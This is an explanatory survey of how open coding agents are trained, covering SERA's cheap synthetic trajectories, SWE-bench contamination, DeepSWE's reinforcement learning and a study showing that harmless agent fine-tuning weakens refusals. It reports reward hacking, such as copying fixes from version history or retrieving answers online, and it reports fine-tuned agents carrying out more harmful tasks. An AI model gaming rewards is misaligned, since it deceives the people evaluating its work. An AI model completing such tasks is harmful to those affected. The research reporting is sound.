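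Weak starting models can gain a lot from large datasets. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved less than 10% of SWE-bench Verified. SFT on about 12,600 trajectories from two stronger teacher models raised that to 57.8%, and RL then raised it to 61.4%. Selection also played a part, because the researchers left out tasks that the teachers always or never solved. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), small models trained on 15,000 tool-use examples clearly outperformed those trained on 5,000, mostly when the training used RL.

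Han compared adding more training examples with choosing better ones, using a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Doubling the training set from 500 to 1,000 trajectories cut the loss on held-out trajectories by about 12.7%. Choosing the best 500 or 1,000 by a quality score, instead of at random, cut it by less than 1%. With 2,000 trajectories, choosing by quality cut the loss by 3.6% on test trajectories that also had high quality scores, but made no difference on randomly chosen ones. Han measured loss because a model this small solves almost no SWE-bench tasks, so the results may not carry over to task success or to a model as strong as GLM-4.5.

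Other studies offer more support for small datasets. Fine-tuning on 1,170 examples from *C-World* (2026), a system that generates practice environments for agents, produced higher scores on the Berkeley leaderboard than fine-tuning on datasets about a hundred times larger, but even the best score was only about 30%. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) fine-tuned one 30-billion-parameter coding model on differently chosen sets of trajectories, and its results suggest that how an agent worked matters as well as whether it succeeded.

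Recent training recipes still use far more than 78 examples. *AgentOmnia* (2026) fine-tuned its model separately on each source of trajectories to find where more data stopped helping. It then set the amount from each source accordingly, for a total of 53,000 training examples.

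## SERA: the cost of training an open coding agent

Training on tens of thousands of trajectories is practical only if each one is cheap. In January 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, published SERA, a method that brought the price below 20 cents per trajectory. Ai2 also calls the resulting models SERA. Training on about 25,000 of these trajectories roughly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified, the usual test of fixing real software problems. Published prices for SERA range from $400 to $12,000 and cover different things.

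### Tasks made from random functions

The training tasks for a coding agent usually end in a patch, a list of lines to remove from a codebase and lines to add. SWE-smith, a 2025 method, makes these tasks from projects whose tests all pass. It inserts a bug that makes some tests fail, has a language model write a report of the problem, and has the teacher try to fix the bug. If the tests pass again, SWE-smith adds the trajectory to the training set. Every project therefore needs a working test environment, and a project with few tests yields few tasks.

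SERA needs neither tests nor bugs. Shen and colleagues gave the teacher, usually the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, a working codebase in a scaffold called SWE-agent, where it could view files, edit them and run commands. The method has four steps:

1. Software picks a function at random and one of 51 kinds of bug, then prompts the teacher to fix a bug of that kind related to that function. The teacher explores the code and changes something, which produces a trajectory and a first patch, P₁.
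2. The teacher rereads this trajectory and writes a description of the change, in the style of a pull request.
3. Starting again from the original code, with only the description to go on, the teacher tries to make the same change. This produces a second trajectory and a second patch, P₂.
4. A program compares the two patches line by line.

Since there is usually no bug to find, the teacher often adds a missing check, tidies the code or corrects the documentation. Dettmers (2026), one of SERA's developers, recalls that the team at first saw such changes as a problem but later wanted them, because much real programming is work of this kind. The teacher also checks whether its first change fits the prompt, and it rejected about 2% of these changes. A codebase with 1,000 functions allows 51,000 different prompts, so a single project can supply plenty of data.

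The comparison in step 4 uses line-level recall, the share of the first patch's changes that also appear in the second:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

As an invented example, take a function that converts a price from text to a number with the line `return float(text)`. It crashes on empty text and on "1,299". The first patch changes four lines:

| Change in the first patch | Also in the second patch? |
|---|---|
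| Removes `return float(text)` | Yes |
| Adds `if not text:` | No, it adds `if text == "":` |
| Adds `return None` | Yes |
| Adds `return float(text.replace(",", ""))` | Yes |

Three of the four changes match, so r is 0.75. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified if r is 1, soft-verified if it is between 0 and 1, and unverified if it is 0. These names can mislead, because recall measures overlap, not correctness. The two patches above do the same thing to any text, yet r is below 1. If the second patch had contained all four changes plus a line that broke the program, r would be 1, because the formula ignores extra lines.

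The team ran the method on 121 codebases that SWE-smith's developers had already packaged, and released more than 200,000 trajectories. The training data contains none of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but in step 2 the teacher saw a sample description from that benchmark, so the training tasks imitate the benchmark's style.

### SWE-bench Verified in late 2026

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, with 231 from the web framework Django. The agent gets the text of a real bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. Its patch must make certain failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewing each one.

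In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because many of its tests are faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the bug report. A score much above 84% would therefore suggest that the model had already seen the answers.

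Some models have that knowledge because the problems and their fixes are public. Given a snippet of one bug report, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a third problem when given little more than its ID. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

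Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified, largely because they can compare their results with so many earlier ones. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (October 2026), the open-weight models MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 75.5% and 72.6% without further training. Contamination matters less when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because anything the starting model had already seen can affect both scores. It could still inflate the gain if training makes the model better at using fixes it partly remembers, but the gain is more trustworthy than the absolute score.

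### From 24.4% to 49.5%

Shen and colleagues updated all of Qwen3-32B's parameters in three passes through the data. They cut off training trajectories at about 32,000 tokens and tested the models with two context lengths.

| Model | Training trajectories | Score at 32,000 tokens | Score at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | | 24.4% | |
| SERA, taught by GLM-4.5-Air | 16,000 | 46.6% | 51.7% |
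| SERA, taught by GLM-4.6 | 25,224 | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (teacher) | | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| GLM-4.6 (teacher) | | 60.8% | |
| Devstral-Small-2 (24B) | | 50.0% | 59.1% |

An agent that fills its context before finishing a fix usually fails, so a longer context raises scores without further training. Doubling the context length added about 5 points to the SERA models and 9 to Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight coding model from Mistral. Devstral's developers had trained it on longer contexts, and it reached 68.0% with 256,000 tokens. SERA therefore matches Devstral only at the shorter length, which needs much less memory.

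The first few hundred trajectories produced a surprising share of the gain. Training on only 400 from GLM-4.5-Air, which cost $75, raised the score from 24.4% to 33.5%. After that, each doubling of the data added about two and a half points. LIMI's 78 examples seem to have helped mainly by adapting a model to its scaffold, and something similar probably happened here. The SERA models depend heavily on SWE-agent's conventions. Shen and colleagues report that a different scaffold, or even slightly different formatting of tool results, makes them significantly worse. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, their model tries to call a submission tool that doesn't exist, even with a program that translates between the two formats. They tested on no other benchmark, so it is unknown how much of the 25-point gain would hold elsewhere.

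The gain is far too large to be noise, but many smaller differences reported in this field could be. Across 78 experimental conditions, each run three times, the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.2 points and sometimes as high as 3. Papers on coding agents often report improvements of 1 to 3 points from a single run.

### What each price buys

These prices assume that an H100 costs $2 per hour. Generating one trajectory on rented GPUs takes 0.065 GPU-hours, or $0.13, and training on it costs $0.056, for a total of $0.187. Buying the teacher's output through the API of its developer, Zhipu AI, brings the total to $0.092 with GLM-4.5-Air or $0.170 with GLM-4.6.

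| Price | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| $400 | Matching earlier open-source results |
| $1,300 | Adapting the model to one codebase |
| $2,000 (40 GPU-days) | Surpassing earlier fully open models |
| About $4,300 (calculated from the price per trajectory) | The 25,224 trajectories behind the 49.5% model |
| $12,000 | Matching leading industry models |

The lowest and highest figures come from Ai2's announcement, as reported in The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos*. The article links both to a training run of 40 GPU-days, which would cost $1,920. The $400 most likely refers to the cost of matching SkyRL-Agent, an earlier model that scored 39.4%. Shen and colleagues put that cost at $352, for about 1,900 trajectories.

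SERA puts the cost of matching DeepSWE, which scored 42.2%, at $1,920. That would buy about 10,300 trajectories, which should be enough to beat DeepSWE by a few points.

The best model cost more than that. Its trajectories come to about $4,300 at $0.170 each. This figure may be too low, because the published price appears to cover only one run of the teacher per trajectory, while every trajectory from step 3 requires a run of step 1 first. Counting both runs gives about $7,200.

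The $12,000 is a forecast. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to their results with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher:

y = c − a · x⁻ᵇ

Here y is the score, x is the cost in thousands of dollars, c is the score that unlimited spending would approach, and a and b describe how quickly the gains shrink. The paper puts the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2 at $9,000 in its introduction, $7,000 or $15,000 in one appendix, and $6,000 to $47,000 in another, depending on the teacher and on who runs it. The fitted value of c is about 70%, although the teacher scores only 50.5%. The curve fits the measured range well, but forecasts far beyond that range are unreliable.

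For a single codebase, the paper gives a cost of $1,300 for 8,000 trajectories, but at $0.187 each they should cost about $1,500. The $1,300 figure fits 7,000 trajectories better. Dettmers writes that generating that many takes 19 GPU-days, which comes to $912, and training on them adds $392, for a total of $1,304. The $1,300 also covers only the trajectories used in training. The team generated 46,000 to 54,000 for each test codebase, which would have cost $6,000 to $7,000.

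### The 57-fold and 26-fold savings

A SWE-smith trajectory costs an estimated $0.52 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher. Nearly half of that, 22 cents, is for repeated input, even at Anthropic's discounted rate. Each call to the model includes the conversation so far, so over an average of 35 calls the repeated input adds up to 749,000 tokens, compared with only 7,700 tokens of output. Writing the bug report costs another 5 cents. The estimate excludes the labour of setting up test environments.

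SERA's trajectories are thus about 2.8 times cheaper on rented chips. Shen and colleagues get their figure of 57 times cheaper by comparing the cost of reaching the same score. SWE-smith reached 32.6% with about 6,400 trajectories, for $3,395. By their curve, SERA reaches that score with about 320, for $60. Most of the saving comes from needing 20 times fewer trajectories.

This comparison flatters SERA, because SWE-smith's 32.6% came from training Qwen 2.5, an older model, and SERA's from Qwen3, which scored 24.4% before any training. The researchers also ran fairer tests on Qwen3-32B:

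| Method | Teacher | Trajectories | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 25.3% |
| SERA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 30.0% |
| SERA | GLM-4.5-Air | 4,933 | 38.5% |

Changing the method added 4.7 points, and changing the teacher added another 8.5, although the two teachers score about equally well on the benchmark. GLM-4.5-Air is probably the better teacher because its trajectories contain longer and more detailed reasoning. When Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning from 4,200 of them and left only the tool calls, the trained model's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below its score before training. SWE-smith would presumably also improve with GLM-4.5-Air as its teacher, and would become much cheaper. SERA's data is about as good as data checked with tests, and much easier to make. With the same teacher and about 10% less data, SERA scored 48.5%,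 compared with 49.9% for the basic data mixture from another project, BugPilot.

The 26-fold saving is relative to SkyRL-Agent, which was trained with RL for 4,601 H100-hours at a cost of $9,202. Training SERA to the same score costs $352. The saving relative to DeepSWE, another RL model, is 9.6-fold. But SERA's cost doesn't include training the teacher model it imitates, which someone else paid for, and neither RL model needed a teacher.

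### Verification, teachers and codebases

Checking the trajectories made no clear difference. Shen and colleagues trained models on second-run trajectories with recall of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the results were about the same at every dataset size up to 7,400 trajectories. First-run trajectories, which have nothing to be compared with, worked equally well. The model that scored 49.5% was trained only on trajectories with a recall of 0.

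However, a recall of 0 means no line matched, and the patch could still be good. Nobody ran tests on these patches, so it's unknown how many were wrong. The team also suspects that small datasets mostly teach a model to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, and that correct code may begin to matter once the model has learned these skills. In AgentTuning, keeping only successful trajectories helped a lot, perhaps because failed attempts at short household or shopping tasks contain less useful work than an imperfect patch.

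Later researchers mostly agree that success is a crude filter for training trajectories. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) describes training on successful and failed trajectories, on the grounds that failures contain useful examples of diagnosing errors. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compares ways of building trajectories with the same teacher and amount of data. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.8 points higher when trained on its more carefully constructed trajectories than on ones that had merely passed the tests.

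How the researchers handled long trajectories affected the results more than recall did. About a quarter of the trajectories exceeded 32,000 tokens. Training on 3,000 that only just exceeded this limit, with their ends cut off, gave 43.0%, compared with 40.6% for trajectories that fit completely and 37.5% for a random choice of overlong ones. Losing the final steps does little harm because they often consist of submitting the patch, but losing half the work is harmful.

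The stronger teacher, GLM-4.6, seems to have helped only with large amounts of data. With 16,000 trajectories, its student scored 47.1%, and GLM-4.5-Air's student scored 46.6%. When the starting model was Qwen3-8B, both teachers' students scored 31.7%. Shen and colleagues conclude that the weaker teacher's data stops helping sooner. But they list no results for GLM-4.5-Air beyond 16,000 trajectories, so the 49.5% model's lead may come partly from its larger training set.

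The clearest improvement came from training on data from the codebase the agent would work on. After training on 8,000 trajectories from Django, the model solved 52.2% of the Django problems, compared with 45.6% after training on 10,000 general trajectories. The team did the same for two other projects in the benchmark, Sympy and Sphinx. The filters in this table remove trajectories with very long patches and, for Sphinx, also those with very long tool results.

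| Codebase | Student, no filter | Student, best filter | Teacher | Student at 64,000 tokens | Teacher at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 49.9% | 52.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| Sympy | 46.7% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Sphinx | 32.3% | 37.1% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

The paper presents this as evidence that a specialized student can match or exceed its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. That holds for two of the three codebases at the shorter context length, and only with the filter that scored best on each. A company with a private codebase would have no benchmark for choosing a filter. The team rates its confidence that the student matches the teacher as low. All three codebases are also public, so Qwen3 had probably been trained on their code, and the method remains untested on private code.

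### The limit set by the teacher

SERA's students scored 4 points below GLM-4.5-Air and 11 below GLM-4.6. More data narrows this gap, but once a student has caught up with its teacher, Shen and colleagues recommend switching to a stronger teacher instead of generating more data.

This limit keeps rising for anyone training a small open model, because new open-weight teachers keep appearing. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 75.5%, which is 25 points above GLM-4.5-Air's score at 32,000 tokens, although the tests used different setups.

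### What the price leaves out

The largest omitted costs are those of training Qwen3-32B and the GLM teachers, which the companies that released the models paid. The method depends on these models because it fine-tunes Qwen3-32B to imitate the GLM teachers.

The price also leaves out labor and failed experiments. Dettmers began working on coding agents in August 2024, and five people eventually worked on SERA. Before they arrived at the method, they tried teaching code search and editing separately, then inserting real bugs. They used 32 GPUs at first and 96 later. At $2 an hour per GPU, 32 GPUs cost about $46,000 a month, many times the advertised price of a finished model.

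Someone repeating the work now can avoid most of the original research cost because the team released its code and data, so there is no need to generate new trajectories. At 5.6 cents per trajectory, training on the 25,224 used for the 49.5% model costs about $1,400, and a first attempt with 400 costs about $22.

### Newer agents in 2026

Much of the later work tests agents on Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works at a command line. Version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks in areas such as software engineering, security and biology, and version 2.1 repairs 28 of them. *Terminal-Universe* (2026), from September, collects results for several fine-tuned open models:

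| Fine-tuned model | Starting model | Training examples | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal | Qwen3-32B | 490,000 | 27.4% |
| OpenThinker-Agent | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | 26.2% |
| Terminal-Lego | Qwen3-32B | 15,300 | 24.3% |
| SkillSynth | Qwen3-32B | 10,700 | 29.6% |
| Meta-Task | Qwen3-32B | 3,200 | 31.8% |
| CLI-Universe | Qwen3-32B | 6,000 | 33.4% |
| Terminal-Universe | Qwen3.5-27B | 32,000 | 52.8% |

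Among the models built on Qwen3-32B, CLI-Universe, trained on 6,000 examples, scored 6 points higher than Nemotron-Terminal, trained on 490,000. The models also differ in their teachers and tasks, so this doesn't show that more data hurts, but it does show that training a good terminal agent doesn't require hundreds of thousands of examples. *Meta-Task* (2026) describes training a LoRA adapter on eight A100s, so the hardware can be modest as well.

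The starting model made a bigger difference than any of the datasets. Qwen3.5-27B scored about 41.6% before Terminal-Universe's training, well above every fine-tuned version of the older and slightly larger Qwen3-32B. Training still improved the newer model. *FACET* (2026) used only 1,200 successful trajectories to raise Qwen3.5-27B from 40.8% to 47.6% on version 2.1, close to the 49.1% scored by a 397-billion-parameter model in the same family.

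Generating trajectories is still the main expense, according to *DCAS* (2026), which reports consistent gains in several unfamiliar scaffolds from training on only 576 trajectories. It attributes these gains to generating the trajectories in a scaffold that makes the agent plan explicitly. If this is correct, choosing the scaffold carefully could reduce SERA's dependence on SWE-agent.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a larger project, with a set of about 430,000 trajectories, most of them from GLM-5.2. At the $0.170 per trajectory that SERA paid with GLM-4.6, a set of that size would cost about $73,000. The strongest open-weight models are far ahead of all these small agents. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before Cognition trained it further. Fine-tuning a small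 model makes sense mainly for someone who needs an agent that is cheap to run, private or adapted to particular code.

RL has also become cheaper since the comparison behind SERA's 26-fold saving. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train Qwen3.5-9B on eight H100 machines for one to two days. Assuming the usual eight chips per machine, the computing would cost about $3,000 to $6,000. Renting the isolated environments in which the agent practises would add about $3,150. The trained model scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, about the same as the best fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which is more than three times its size.

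## DeepSWE: learning by trial and error in a live environment

DeepSWE, a coding agent that the Agentica team and the cloud company Together AI released in July 2025, learned by trial and error instead of imitating a stronger model as SERA's models did. It started from the same Qwen3-32B, attempted programming tasks repeatedly, and learned from which attempts passed the tests. According to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), training used 4,500 tasks and took six days on 64 H100s. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. At $2 an hour per GPU, the training would cost about $18,400, roughly ten times the cost of SERA's later training to a similar score.

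The tasks came from R2E-Gym, a collection of software problems that each run in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The team left out any task from the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The agent could run commands, search the code, edit files and submit its work. A program then ran a sample of the project's tests and gave a reward of 1 if they all passed within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a sparse reward because the model gets one number for an attempt that may take dozens of steps.

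### Eight attempts at one task

DeepSWE's training used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, in this case eight, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. GRPO compares the reward rᵢ of each attempt with the average of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the model's own tokens more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. As in SFT, training ignores the tool results. It also limits how far one update can shift any token's probability.

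Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. DeepSWE's developers instead compared each attempt with the average of the other seven and did not divide by the standard deviation, which gives 0.86 and −0.29. Dividing by it would have put extra weight on very easy and very hard tasks, where nearly all attempts end the same way.

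Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful agent first spent ten steps reading the wrong file, training reinforces those steps as strongly as the fix. This effect should average out, since such detours also occur in failed attempts, but only over a great many attempts.

### Why a weak model learns little

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the share of groups with at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

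| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Groups with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% | 34% |
| 30% | 94% | 94% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 57% |

Each DeepSWE update used 64 tasks. At a success rate of 1%, only about five of them would have taught the model anything.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so even a model with a decent average can fail every attempt on most of them. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same R2E-Gym tasks and reports that an agent with only a command line failed to solve as many as 50 of 64. The DeepSWE team also tried tasks from SWE-smith and another collection, SWE-Gym, but the model often failed every attempt at a task and improved little.

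SFT is the usual remedy, because it raises the success rate before RL begins. Song and colleagues followed this order in training SWE-Master, which began as a very weak coding agent. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the same RL training added 7.8 points after SFT but only 4.0 without it. The higher success rate can't fully explain this difference, because SFT had raised it only from 31.9% to 35.2%. SFT had also taught the model to try more varied fixes, which gives RL more to compare.

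SFT can also hinder later RL. The DeepSWE team first trained Qwen3-32B on trajectories from Claude models, in four variants, and none of them improved after 100 rounds of RL. One possible reason is that imitation makes a model's attempts too similar. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) counted the different sequences of searches that a search agent tried in 64 attempts at a question. The starting model averaged 40, and after SFT it averaged 15. Qwen3-32B already solved 23% of its test problems, so it needed SFT less than a weaker model would.

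### Running 100,000 attempts

SFT uses trajectories that exist before training starts, but in RL the model has to produce them during training, because each update changes the model and makes its earlier attempts less relevant. DeepSWE's 200 updates, with 512 attempts each, add up to about 100,000 attempts, at about 18 cents of GPU time per attempt. That is almost the same as SERA's price per trajectory, so RL costs more mainly because it needs so many more attempts.

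The price leaves out the ordinary processors that run the containers. The team ran several DeepSWE experiments at once, and their thousands of containers crashed the software that managed them. The team then had to spread the work over a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores. Large developers work at a much larger scale. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that Alibaba used 20,000 parallel environments in the RL for its coding model Qwen3-Coder.

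GPUs also sit idle while containers start up or tests run. Cao and colleagues overlapped these stages across attempts, which made generating attempts 1.55 times faster. Their software is free to use, as is Nvidia's *ProRL Agent* (2026), which runs the attempts as a service separate from training. Tools like these spare a small team much of the engineering, but the team still has to build the tasks and a reliable way to score attempts.

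A fault in the environment can corrupt training. In a smaller experiment with a web-research agent, Cao and colleagues had too few GPUs running the model that summarized web pages. Requests to that model timed out, which lowered the agent's rewards, and training took several updates to recover.

### Rewards that a model can game

RL reinforces whatever earns the reward, including reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. A coding agent could copy the real developers' fix from a project's version history, so Song and colleagues disabled the commands `git log` and `git show`. Cao and colleagues found a similar shortcut when they tested their research agent on a set of science questions. It sometimes retrieved the answers from public web pages, so they blocked sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

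Partial credit can make rewards less sparse, but it gives the model more to exploit. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, trained models to write function calls. In one version, a wrong call still earned 0.2 for the right format and 0.2 for naming the right function. This model scored 76.6% on questions from real users, while a model rewarded only when everything was correct scored 80.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to reward hacking, although the scores alone don't prove it. Mohsin and colleagues kept partial credit but capped its effect. A correct patch earns 3.0 points, and everything else combined can shift the reward by at most 2.6, so a wrong patch never outscores a correct one.

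Rewarding an attempt that really fixes the bug can still reinforce bad habits. The DeepSWE team saw agents that fixed a bug in the first ten steps, failed to detect the fix, and kept changing random files until time ran out. Rewarding these attempts eventually made performance collapse. The team then excluded from training any attempt that hit a limit on time, length or steps, so the model could earn a reward only by submitting its work before reaching a limit.

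### Cheaper and simpler runs

SkyRL-Agent's coding model reached 39.4% with half of DeepSWE's GPU time. Besides using faster software, Cao and colleagues gave the agent a better search tool during training and hints when it got stuck. Both raise the share of attempts that succeed, and so the share of groups the model can learn from. The model did not have the search tool at test time. DeepSWE scored 36.4% in the same simple scaffold, compared with its published 42.2%, so part of its skill probably depended on the scaffold and longer context used in its own tests.

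Two other projects from 2025 applied RL to much shorter tasks:

| System | Starting model | Reward for | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | Passing the project's tests | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42.2% |
| SkyRL-Agent | Qwen3-32B | Passing the project's tests | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 39.4% |
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Giving the exact answer | Seven question sets | 30.4% | 43.1% |
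| Tool-N1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Writing the exact call | Berkeley leaderboard, single-turn | 77.0% | 84.8% |

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) let a model search Wikipedia any number of times and rewarded only the final answer. The trained model scored 43.1%. An untrained model given the results of one search scored 30.4%, and a model trained with RL but no search engine scored 27.6%, so the gain depended on combining RL and search. Without masking of the retrieved text, the score fell to 34.3%. The 43.1% came from PPO, an older method that trains a second model to predict rewards instead of comparing attempts in a group, as GRPO does. GRPO learned faster, but its rewards collapsed after many updates.

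Tool-N1 needs no live environment. Its training examples come from the APIGen and ToolACE datasets, and a program checks whether the model's call matches the recorded one. This allowed Zhang and colleagues to compare SFT and RL on the same 5,518 examples. The choice of method made little difference for single calls. RL scored 83.2%, SFT with written reasoning scored 82.7%, and an even split of the two scored 83.2%.

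Skills from RL carry over only modestly to other kinds of task. Cao and colleagues' coding model gained only 1.2 points on realistic websites and 1.3 on a search test, though they write that it "generalizes effectively". Its 2.5-point gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to two more tasks out of 80. Mohsin and colleagues saw larger gains on other coding benchmarks. RL raised their model's score by 4.5 points to 20.2% on SWE-bench Pro, and by 7.6 points to 31.8% on SWE-PolyBench.

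Among the 2026 results, Song and colleagues' 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified is far above DeepSWE's score, but RL added only the last 3.6 points. Most of the gain came from SFT on trajectories from two stronger models. Mohsin and colleagues had no stronger teacher, and RL added more than twice as much as SFT. With good enough trajectories, SFT alone can beat RL. Hu and colleagues retested MUA-RL-32B, a customer-service agent trained with RL, and it averaged 45.0% on τ²-bench. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, trained only with SFT, averaged 74.2%, though the comparison did not control for differences in starting models or data.

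All these models are far behind the best agents of any kind, which had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026). Some of that score probably reflects fixes the agents' models had already seen.

### New ability or greater reliability

A model whose score rises from 23% to 42% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The difference affects how much ability anyone could add to a released model with RL, including the kind of misuser OpenAI tried to imitate with its gpt-oss models. Researchers usually distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If RL adds only reliability, the starting model's pass@k should approach the trained model's as k grows.

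*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in mathematics and programming, the starting models could already produce the reasoning seen in the RL-trained models. The range of problems the models could solve often shrank during RL training, whereas learning from a teacher could extend it. A 2026 review, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, still describes the limits of the starting model as "largely unbreached". It attributes this to sparse rewards, the huge number of possible actions and the fact that the model learns only from its own attempts.

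Zhai and colleagues argue that agents are different, because a tool's result can lead the model to an approach it would not have found by thinking alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions and tested it on 100 that required two searches, with the second depending on the first. Given 64 attempts at each question, the starting model solved 77 questions at least once, the RL model 81 and the SFT model 73.

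The evidence that RL beat the starting model is weak. The RL model solved five questions that the starting model didn't and failed one that the starting model solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve it, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 attempts about half the time. On a single attempt, the RL model did slightly worse than the starting model, at 33.5% against 36.3%. The evidence that RL beat SFT is stronger, since the RL model solved nine questions that the SFT model didn't and failed only one that the SFT model solved. But the SFT examples were built from the dataset's annotations and may have been unusually uniform.

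Mohsin and colleagues offer better evidence that RL adds ability, from 270 software problems held out of training. RL raised the single-attempt score from 35.2% to 43.0%, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 51.1% to 60.7%. The gap grew with more attempts, whereas it should have shrunk if RL had only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Eight attempts are few, though, and the starting model might still catch up after hundreds.

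The two sides are closer than they sound, since Zhai and colleagues themselves conclude that RL mostly shifts the model towards strategies it already had, and that this shift brings new questions within reach. A fix that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone using an agent without a way to recognize it. DeepSWE solved 71.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but scored 59.0% when other models and generated tests had to pick the best of the 16. RL can turn a rare success into a common one, but if the model never succeeds, RL has nothing to reinforce, and the missing skill has to come from a teacher, easier tasks or a better starting model.

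## How harmless agent training weakens refusals

Agent training teaches a model to complete tasks, whether by imitating a teacher or by trial and error. It can also make the model more likely to carry out harmful requests, even when every training task is harmless. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) at KAIST, a South Korean university, showed this with five models in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. After training, all five completed more harmful tasks, and in most tests they refused fewer.

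### Five models before and after

The KAIST team fine-tuned three open-weight models on trajectories of agents doing ordinary web-browsing and coding work. They trained on the two datasets separately, with one pass through each. They also trained two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the coding data.

The web agents then attempted 165 ordinary tasks from the WebArena-Lite benchmark and 63 harmful ones on WebDojo, a set of seven imitation websites that the team built. The harmful tasks include buying illegal goods and posting abuse, and none needs more than four steps. The coding agents attempted 124 of ALFWorld's household tasks by writing Python. Their safety test was 2,085 requests from RedCode-Exec to run dangerous code in a sealed environment, such as code that deletes the file listing a computer's user accounts.

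| Model and training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
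| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Much of the added harm came from the models' greater skill. On the web tasks, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often after training, yet GLM completed twice as many harmful tasks and Qwen four times as many. Before training, they had neither completed nor refused most of these tasks, because they could barely operate a website. Llama completed 24 more of the 63 harmful tasks but refused only 15 fewer, so weaker refusals probably explain part of its increase. Refusals fell most clearly for Llama on the web tasks and for Llama, GLM and Gemini on the coding tasks.

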